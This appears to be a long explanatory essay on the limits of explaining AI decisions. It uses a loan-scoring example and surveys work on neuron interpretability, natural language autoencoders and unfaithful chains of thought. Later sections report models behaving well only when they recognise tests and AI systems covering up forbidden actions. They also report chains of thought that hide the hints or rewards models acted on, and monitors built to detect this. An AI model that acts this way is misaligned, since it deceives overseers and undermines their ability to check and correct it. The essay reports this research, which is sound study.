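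The theorem does not cover every case. Attributions are reliable for weighted sums, and the plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a very small change. In the example, the gradient would be +2 for model 1 and −2 for model 2. This does not contradict Günther and colleagues, who ask what we can infer from the gradient about the model's behaviour further from the input.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model many times. A lender that wants to know what score an income of 35,000 would produce can enter 35,000. This is better than an attribution, but it requires access to the model, which the applicant usually doesn't have. The lender also can't infer the score for 32,000 from the scores for 30,000 and 35,000 without knowing how fast the score can change.

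### The cost of finding an explanation

Running a model a few times is cheap, but some questions can take far more runs than any computer could manage. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study how the work grows with the size of the model. They imagine a journal whose software rejects a paper, and three answers that the editor could give the author:

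- The journal would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. This is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision.
- The software rejected the paper because it had more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and nothing else about it could have made a difference. Such a set of facts is called a sufficient reason, and the shortest one is the most useful.
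- The journal accepts only 1 in 20 papers that cite none of its own articles. To find this figure, the editor has to count how many of the possible papers with that feature the software would accept.

The results are for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

| Question | Decision trees | Weighted sums | Neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest change that reverses the output | easy | easy | hard |
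| Shortest sufficient reason | hard | easy | harder still |
| Number of possible inputs with a given output | easy | hard | hard |

"Easy" means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method can guarantee an answer that quickly for every model, assuming that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Fifty yes-or-no inputs have about a quadrillion combinations, and a computer that tried a million of them per second would need about 36 years. Neural networks are the hardest or tied for hardest on every question, which fits the common opinion that they are the least interpretable, but neither trees nor weighted sums are better than the other on every question. Barceló and colleagues also found that some questions are harder to answer for deep networks than for shallow ones.

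Barceló and colleagues' results are about the worst case, and they do not claim that a question is hard for people because it is hard for a computer. If a change to no more than three of the 50 inputs would reverse the output, a computer can find one by trying 20,875 combinations, which takes a fraction of a second. The search becomes impractical only when the smallest change involves many inputs, and few people would want such an answer. Sufficient reasons are a more serious problem. Even if someone proposes a short one, it is hard to confirm for a neural network, because that requires showing that no combination of the other inputs would change the output.

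Allowing exceptions, so that a sufficient reason only has to settle the output in, say, 95% of cases, can make such a reason harder to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) examines how far allowing exceptions helps. For a decision tree, finding a reason with no superfluous facts is easy if it must hold without exception, but earlier researchers had proved that this becomes hard once exceptions are allowed. The difficulty arises because an extra fact can make an output less certain. Knowing that an applicant has missed a payment might make a refusal 95% likely, and learning that they also have a high income might reduce this to 60%. A program that drops facts one at a time can therefore stop too soon, because removing any single fact would allow too many exceptions even though removing two together would not.

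The problem disappears for global explanations, which identify the inputs that determine the model's output on average across all applicants. An extra fact can mislead in one case, but on average it never makes the output harder to predict. Bassan and colleagues use this to prove that a program can start with all the inputs, repeatedly drop the least useful one, and reliably reach a set with nothing superfluous. This works even for neural networks, provided the average is over a fixed set of data. The corresponding task for local explanations stays hard. No fast method can guarantee finding a local reason within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible size.

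This is a problem for the refused applicant, who wants a local explanation of which of their own figures settled their case. A lender can efficiently work out that income and missed payments settle most of its decisions, and an auditor might find that useful, but it doesn't tell the applicant what settled theirs.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even if an exact explanation required no computation, it would still depend on which model the lender happened to choose. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generates 10,000 artificial credit scores from a known formula. The formula starts at 850, adds 2.5 points for each unit of credit history, and subtracts points for credit inquiries, late payments and the share of available credit in use. Li then trains several kinds of model on these scores, all with low error, and calculates SHAP values for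 each.

The five models' attributions differ, even though the true formula is only a weighted sum. Under the formula, credit history should have an average attribution of 31.25 points, but the models' figures range from 27.7 to 35.4. Two of the models also rank late payments above credit use, the reverse of the correct order. But all five rank inquiries first and credit history second, as the formula does.

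Li traces the differences to the data, which do not determine a single model. Rudin's Rashomon sets of almost equally accurate models arise in the same way. As an extreme case, suppose that everyone in a lender's records spends exactly a third of their income on rent. A model that gives 2 points for every 10,000 of income would then give every past applicant the same score as one that gives 6 points for every 10,000 of rent. The first model's attributions all go to income, and the second's to rent. Both sets of attributions are faithful, but an applicant who moved to a more expensive flat would gain points under the second model and nothing under the first.

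Whether the disagreement is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. Li calls an explanation faithful if it matches the true relationships in the data, and by that standard at most one of two conflicting attributions can be right. An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused them only needs an explanation of that lender's model, even if another model would have a different one. But the disagreement is a serious problem if the lender presents the attribution as a fact about what makes people repay.

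Li also proves a formal result related to Rudin's claim. If an explanation is systematically wrong about some group of inputs, a shift in the population towards that group will increase its errors, even if the model remains accurate. Suppose the explanation's average error is 0.5 higher than the model's for the self-employed, but at first within 0.01 of the model's across all applicants. If the lender then draws an extra tenth of its applicants from the self-employed, the explanation's average error will be at least 0.04 higher than the model's (0.1 × 0.5 − 0.01). Any simplification that gets some inputs badly wrong is at risk, though the theorem doesn't show that every explanation is systematically wrong about some group.

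Li's remedy is to combine many explanations that predict about equally well, using language models to write and revise them. This made predictions more accurate in tests on customer departures, patient survival and clicks on a video platform. It may well be a good way to learn about customers or patients, but a combination of explanations from several models does not explain the one model that refused the applicant.

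### What remains possible

The theorems apply only when people want something more convenient than the complete record of the calculation. None of these results shows that any output lacks an explanation. Suzuki and Wang show limits on explanations that are both short and complete. Barceló, Bassan and their colleagues show limits on how efficiently a computer can find the shortest reasons. Günther, Bilodeau and their colleagues show limits on what people can infer from an explanation without knowing anything else about the model. Li's example shows why an explanation of one model should not be treated as an explanation of the world.

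For a refused loan, the limits on inference matter most, because Suzuki and Wang's bound rules nothing out for a yes-or-no output and many useful counterfactuals are small enough to find quickly. The applicant can't do anything about these limits, but the lender can disclose how deep or smooth its model is, run the model on the exact change the applicant has in mind, or give a rule and guarantee that it has no exceptions.

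The guarantee would help the applicant most, but it also poses the most mathematical difficulty. Günther and colleagues prove that an anchor without exceptions is informative however complex the model is. But confirming that a rule has no exceptions is much the same task as confirming a sufficient reason, which Barceló and colleagues prove to be hard for neural networks. The task is easy for decision trees and weighted sums, so a lender that wants to give applicants guarantees has a reason to choose one of these, even if a neural network would be equally accurate.

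## How much of a large model can be read from the inside

A lender that wants an explainable model may be able to replace its neural network with a decision tree, but a company that uses a language model to answer customers' questions has no such alternative. To explain an answer, the company can study the activity inside the network or ask the model for its reasons. Researchers have tested both methods.

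### Why single neurons seemed to have no clear meaning

The units in a neural network's layers, such as the intermediate values a and b in the lender's small network, are called neurons. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its value is high. One obvious way to read a network is to show it many inputs, note which ones make each neuron fire, and name the neuron after them. This works for some neurons in image models, such as those that fire for curves, but not for those that fire for things that seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, meaning "having several meanings". The best-known example, in the 2014 image model InceptionV1, fired for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

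The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neuron values. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. The table shows a version of this example with invented numbers.

| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- |
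| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tax | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Violins | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Chess | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The five pairs of values are evenly spaced points on a circle. Neuron A is positive for Arabic, tax and rain, so on its own it looks like a meaningless mixture. Reading both neurons is enough to tell all five concepts apart, as long as only one is present. If a text is about Arabic violin music, the values add up to 0.19 and 0.59, which is a weaker version of the pattern for tax and could be mistaken for it. Such mistakes do little harm if the concepts that share neurons rarely occur together.

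A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three other possible causes. In the simplest, a network has two neurons and only two concepts to store. The first concept raises both neurons, and the second raises one and lowers the other. Each neuron then responds to both concepts, although the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

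If superposition is right, researchers should look for meaning in combinations of neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did this for a one-layer language model, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a long list of combinations, called features, and rewrites the first network's activity at any moment as a sum of a few of them. The method found many features that people could interpret, and much of the field spent the next two years applying it to bigger models.

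### Cammarata's rereading

Nick Cammarata, now at the startup Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron a textbook example. On 15 October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and others had misread it. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that pool-table corners and the fronts of bullet trains also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times, it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

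The new reading is better than the old one because it predicts more of what makes the neuron fire. Someone who thought of it as a cat-and-car neuron would not have expected it to fire for a pool table.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things develop through what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron branches out from its first meaning to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired for "pr" and for seemingly random strings in web addresses, which turned out to contain more words with "pr" when he decoded them. Superposition would group unrelated things in one neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas generalization groups things that the network represents as similar. If Cammarata is right, researchers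 can study neurons without first separating them into features.

He supports this with counts from language models. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons, and in 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of them. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. *I Can See Everything*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the essay's preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger open model. About 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3 and has promised the details in a companion paper.

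A sample of 500 is large enough to put the 70% within about four points of the true figure, but it is less clear what the percentages count. In the 2023 project, a language model described each neuron and then used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on other text. A neuron passed only if its description predicted well. Having "one main meaning" is a different test, and Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Counting poles, the two directions (up or down) in which a neuron's value can move, also raises the newer figure. A neuron that meant one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two poles with one meaning each.

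Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are more useful units than many people assumed. When they traced which parts of a language model contribute to its outputs, a description needed no more neurons than it did features from sparse autoencoders. This supports studying neurons directly, but some neurons in a short list could still have several meanings.

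### From named neurons to explained outputs

Some researchers were enthusiastic about the essay, and one OpenAI employee thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Others were unconvinced, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considered it little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. His criticism seems too harsh for the cat-and-car neuron, since anyone can test the V-shape reading on new pictures. It is fairer for the essay's last step, that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs. Cammarata labels that step "highly speculative".

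Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. In the "do it yourself" neuron, for example, the steps from "iy" to "diy" to the full phrase make sense in hindsight, but someone who knew only about "iy" would not have predicted the last one. If a label can include any related use that can be explained afterwards, most neurons will count as having one meaning, but the labels will be less useful for predicting what the neurons do. A fairer test would give people only the label and ask them to predict when the neuron fires.

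Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand under 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, according to *Media Monitor*. This is much lower than Cammarata's 90%, but the two figures measure different things. A neuron's name describes what makes it fire, but gives little information about what later layers do with the signal. In the lender's small network, for example, the value a is how far income exceeds debt beyond the first 10,000. Someone who knew only this would not know that a counts three times in the score, or that the network then subtracts b.

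Nanda also worries that examining neurons separately cannot reveal what they do in combination. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons and many more groups of three, and current models are far larger.

He also doubts that researchers could ever guarantee a complete picture. Even if they understood most of a model, the small part they didn't understand could affect a large share of its outputs. Suppose that nobody understands 3% of a model's neurons, that these are scattered at random, and that a typical output depends on 50 neurons. About four outputs in five would then involve at least one of the neurons nobody understands (1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). This may do little harm if someone only wants to know the main reason for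 an answer, but it is a serious gap if a company wants to promise that its model will never do something dangerous.

Cammarata expects the gaps to become easier to fill. He compares the work to a crossword, in which every answer limits what the remaining ones can be, and thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. He expects deception, for example, to come from many smaller parts that researchers would miss if they searched for it directly. If he is right, researchers are closer to understanding the whole network than their partial progress suggests. But the comparison assumes that naming some neurons limits what the others could be doing, and imprecise names would limit this very little.

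### Why two leading teams stopped aiming for completeness

By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up on the near-complete explanation that Cammarata hopes for. Nanda had already told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explained the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems, using whatever partial understanding would help.

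One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which they spent much of 2024 on. They measured progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce a network's activity. The accuracy improved, but nobody could say what a given error meant, or how small it had to be before the features were useful. The team learned more from practical tests. They had predicted, for example, that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features also did poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget things, though they were still good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

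The post's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity connected with recognising tests and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. This made the test informative again, although the researchers did not have a complete explanation of anything the model did.

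Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the more ambitious project could succeed with more time and investment, and they don't think everyone should stop working on it. One critic commenting on the post objected that researchers can hardly ever predict what a major discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have justified their work by its practical benefits ten years later. This is a fair warning about the field as a whole, but it doesn't address the team's complaint that they had learned very little from their old measure of progress.

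A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted, from trying to fully understand networks' mechanisms to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully understanding them had proved difficult, and the need for partial answers had grown. AI systems, including Claude, had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what had led to these actions, and models' outputs and written reasoning were becoming less reliable evidence.

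Both teams made a judgement about how to spend their time, and neither has shown that a complete explanation is impossible. For long outputs, a complete explanation might be too long for anyone to read. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer will therefore get leads and partial accounts from the tools now receiving the most attention.

### Turning activity into sentences

One such tool skips the naming of parts altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a language model to describe another model's activity in ordinary sentences. The activity at one layer, for one token of text, is a long list of numbers called an activation. The method has four steps:

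1. The researchers run the model they want to study on some text and record the activation for one token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives this activation in a slot where it would normally receive a token, along with an instruction to describe it. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and produces a new list of numbers.
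4. A program measures how far the new list is from the original. Training adjusts the reconstructor to make the distance smaller, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small distance.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a plainer account of the same work, calls this a round trip from activation to text and back. The copies can't start with this training, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense. So the researchers first have another model summarise each text up to the chosen token. They then train the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

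The researchers score the result by comparing the rebuilt activations with a crude guess:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect match. Learning from the summaries typically gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. If guessing the mean gives an average error of 10, a score of 0.7 means the method reduces it to 3. Even the best descriptions therefore leave out at least a fifth of the variation in the activations.

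### Whether the sentences are true

A high score shows that the text carries information about the activation, but not that its sentences are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training goal doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about what the activation represents. The two copies could in theory develop a private code that carried the information in, for example, the order of the paragraphs. To check for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

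A false sentence can also improve the match. When the input was about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific royal chronicle that was not in the text. The name could still help the reconstructor because it points towards Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting individual statements and measuring how much worse the match became. Deleting true statements worsened it most on average, followed by false statements related to the text, then unrelated false ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

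The researchers found that the verbalizer made false statements about the input at a substantial rate, and that further training did not reduce that rate. Statements were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Training did make the descriptions more informative in five tests where the researchers knew what information the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one test.

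The checks for false statements covered only statements about the input, which the researchers could read. People most want statements about what the model planned or suspected, and there is no text to check these against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal activity to see whether the output changed as the description implied.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activations at the end of that line suggested that it was already going to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's real activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with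 "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd. The result is good evidence that the activations behind the description influenced the choice of rhyme, but the rest of the description may still be wrong.

In another audit, before Opus 4.6 was released, researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which traces how individual features influence an output, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered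 the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone.

These descriptions fail the factivity requirement because they mix true and false statements, but they can still help a developer, as LIME did with the wolves and huskies. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning the user's supposed native language well before the model wrote anything in it, and even before any plausible clue had appeared. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples in the data. A user with only the description could not have checked the training data or told the useful part from the invented details.

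### What models leave out of their own reasons

A user is more likely to see the reasons the model itself gives. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model generates this text token by token like any other, and it isn't guaranteed to include everything that affected the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether models' chains of thought acknowledge the hints they use. They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer. Others were things a model should arguably report, such as grading code that revealed the answer, or a message saying that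 someone had obtained it through unauthorised access. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged using it. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. For the more troubling hints, the figures were 20% and 29%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so the models were not omitting it to save space. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the settings it acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

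A user can therefore learn something from a chain of thought that mentions a hint, but can't conclude that the model ignored a hint just because the chain of thought leaves it out. If a lender used such a model and passed on its written reasons, a refused applicant might receive a detailed explanation that left out the deciding factor. Testing the model is safer. Chen and colleagues knew that the hints mattered because they ran the same question with and without the hint.

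Chains of thought may be more complete on harder problems than they were in this experiment. Following a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything down. When a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps are part of how it reaches the answer, so a reader has a better chance of seeing what happened.

That protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were their companies' most capable models at the time, and their work is also the hardest for people to check in other ways.

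Natural language autoencoders can reveal some of what these models don't say. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the background instructions indicated that it would be rewarded for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activity did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activity to match, as they had with the rabbit. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they altered the activity at random.

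The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a safety test without saying so. Nobody can observe this directly, so they checked whether the descriptions of the model's activity changed as expected. The descriptions referred to testing more often during tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both the user was designing tests for AI models. Anthropic now bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on tools that turn activity into text, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

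## When an explanation helps the person who receives it

The descriptions that helped Anthropic's researchers find faulty training examples would have been little use to someone who only wanted to know why Claude had answered in Russian. Some philosophers think an explanation's quality always depends on who asked for it.

### Explanations as answers to questions

Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known version of this theory in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he also discusses the question about Adam and the apple. He held that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. The question has a topic (the fact someone asks about), a contrast class (the alternatives they have in mind), and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of answer they want. For the refused applicant, the topic is the refusal, and the alternative might be an approval or the refusal of a neighbour instead.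 The applicant might want to know which inputs lowered the score, or why the lender uses those inputs.

Tim Miller's 2019 review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reached similar conclusions from research in psychology and other social sciences. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. When they explain something, they pick one or two causes from many and adapt what they say to what they think the listener knows. Miller complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

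*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) defines a system as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information they need to draw the right conclusions for a particular purpose. Like Páez, Nyrup and Robinson judge understanding by what people can do with the facts they know.

The purpose of an explanation depends on what the people discussing the system care about, which may differ from what the audience wants. If regulators want applicants to be able to contest refusals, a lender can't prove that its model is explainable by reporting that most applicants were happy with a vague letter.

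Nyrup and Robinson accept that, on their theory, a false account can be a good explanation when truth is not one of the aims. They imagine relatives who ask why an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma. If the relatives believed in astrology, and the only aim were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, the positions of the stars would be a good explanation. But Nyrup and Robinson argue that truth is nearly always one of the aims, and that offering relatives only a coherent story would be paternalistic. This argument works well for loans, because an applicant who wants to contest a refusal or get a different result needs to know something true about the model.

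The definition also accounts for very simple models that help no one. Suppose a rule predicts traffic jams at a junction from activity in one group of pixels on the city's cameras. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, a traffic engineer can follow the rule but can't connect it with anything. If they cover the turn-off to a road that leads to the junction, the engineer can infer that a diversion might make the rule unreliable. If they cover a car park in another part of the city, the engineer knows what the rule refers to but not why it works.

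### Four people who ask about one refusal

The lender's original formula gave the applicant a score of 2, and approval required a 4. At least four people might ask about this result, and they have different decisions to make.

| Person | Decision | Information that helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | Whether to complain, or what to change before reapplying | The missed payment counted, and an income of 40,000 would have been enough |
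| Loan officer | Whether to overrule the model for this applicant | How often the model is wrong about similar people, and what it ignores, such as a recent illness |
| Developer | Whether the model will work for next year's applicants | The formula, the data behind its weights and its errors on new cases |
| Auditor | Whether the model treats groups of applicants lawfully | Refusal and error rates for each group, and any inputs that could stand in for race or sex |

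An explanation written for one of these people serves the others poorly. The applicant's target of 40,000 is only one data point for the auditor, and the applicant can't learn anything about their own file from the auditor's refusal rates. The loan officer's question is the hardest to answer from the model alone. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) list seven questions that someone might ask about a spam filter, including why it disagrees with the user about a particular email. Answering that question requires knowing the user's reasons as well as the filter's calculation. Renftle and colleagues conclude that current methods can answer only questions that amount to asking how to represent a model as a simple function of inputs people understand.

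The lender could put all four texts in one document, but people would have to find the part that concerned them, and extra detail can make them miss something important. A conversation might be better, because an applicant who had no hope of earning 40,000 could ask what else would work. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) argues for treating explanation as an interaction rather than a transfer of information.

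### When a true counterfactual is poor advice

Counterfactuals seem well suited to applicants, who want to know what to do next. Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, gives the example of Sara, whose bank refuses her a loan. The bank looks for the smallest changes to her data that would have reversed the decision, and tells her that her income and savings were too low and that she was too young. Sara may be able to save more, but she can only wait to get older.

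Some developers therefore limit the search to changes that a person can make. This improves the advice, but Baron points out that it can hide grounds for complaint. His second applicant, Alex, suspects that he was rejected because of his race. A search limited to what Alex can change will always leave out race, even if changing that one entry would have led to approval. A dishonest bank could get the same result without an explicit limit by always counting a change of race as larger than a change of income.

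Suppose the lender changes its formula to subtract 2 points for certain postcodes. An applicant there has an income of 40,000, no missed payments and a debt of 30,000, and scores 8 − 0 − 3 − 2 = 3. The lender could truthfully say that paying off 10,000 of the debt, or earning another 5,000, would have been enough. The applicant could do either, get the loan, and never learn that someone with the same finances in the next street would have scored 5 the first time.

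To find such causes, Baron uses a test from the theory of causation developed by Judea Pearl and James Woodward. An input is a cause of the output if some change to it, however large, would change the output with every other input held fixed. The test also works for groups of inputs, which matters if race made a difference only in combination with income. Baron finds that ordinary counterfactuals always identify at least one real cause, or part of one, but can leave out others. A lender can easily test inputs one at a time, but even 20 inputs form more than a million groups, so an auditor would have to choose which groups to test.

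The bank can change Sara's income in the data, leave everything else alone and run the model again. This is an experiment on the model, so a popular version of the argument in The Conversation goes too far when it claims that all the bank can confidently say is that income and credit scores are correlated. But the bank can't learn from this experiment whether earning more would make Sara more likely to repay. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) compares the counterfactuals that researchers use to study causes with those they use to explain AI systems, and finds important differences in how people use and interpret them.

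According to *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021), a what-if needs a causal equation to support it. For the refused applicant, that equation is the loan formula, which also has to stay the same. If the lender retrains its model before the applicant reapplies, meeting a target that was accurate when it was given may no longer be enough to get the loan, unless the lender promises to honour it.

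### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

If the lender published its formula, applicants could predict its decisions, and loan officers might notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that added up weighted inputs. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats and predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see the weights. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

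The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Most guessed what a model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate, while a comparison group had no model. Those who could see the model's two weights predicted it best, but they followed it no more closely than people who had an eight-input model with hidden weights. On average, participants with a model would have done better by copying its predictions.

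The researchers also included a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

The third and fourth experiments suggest why. In the third, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it returned among participants who received no warning, but when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, people who could see the weights did about as well as the others. The researchers think the weights distracted people from the flat itself. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model and at estimating ordinary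 prices.

Predicting a model and judging it are therefore different skills, and an explanation can improve one while making the other worse. A loan applicant mainly needs to predict the model, while a loan officer needs to judge it. A warning that an application is unusual might help the officer more than seeing the formula. The participants were not property experts and the models were all simple sums, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But the experiments are good evidence that people don't necessarily catch more errors when they can see more of the model.

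### Whether people decide better with explanations

Many early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the systems in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the system 87%, and people with the system's help 75%. The explanations may simply have persuaded people to follow a system that was usually right.

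Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a model's yes-or-no recommendations are right 80% of the time, and a loan officer accepts 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The officer then decides correctly in 66% of cases (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5). If an explanation makes the officer 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, the share of correct decisions rises to 72% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4). The officer is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and would have been correct 80% of the time by accepting them all.

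Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people, using a system about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Some saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for an answer.

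On all three tasks, people working with the system were more accurate than either people or the system alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. For the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the system alone scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when people saw the system's confidence and 88% when people also saw the words behind its recommendation. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. When the system was wrong, explaining only the recommended answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions. It made them about 5% more accurate on the book reviews, possibly because most people found the system's mistakes on that task easy to spot.

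*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

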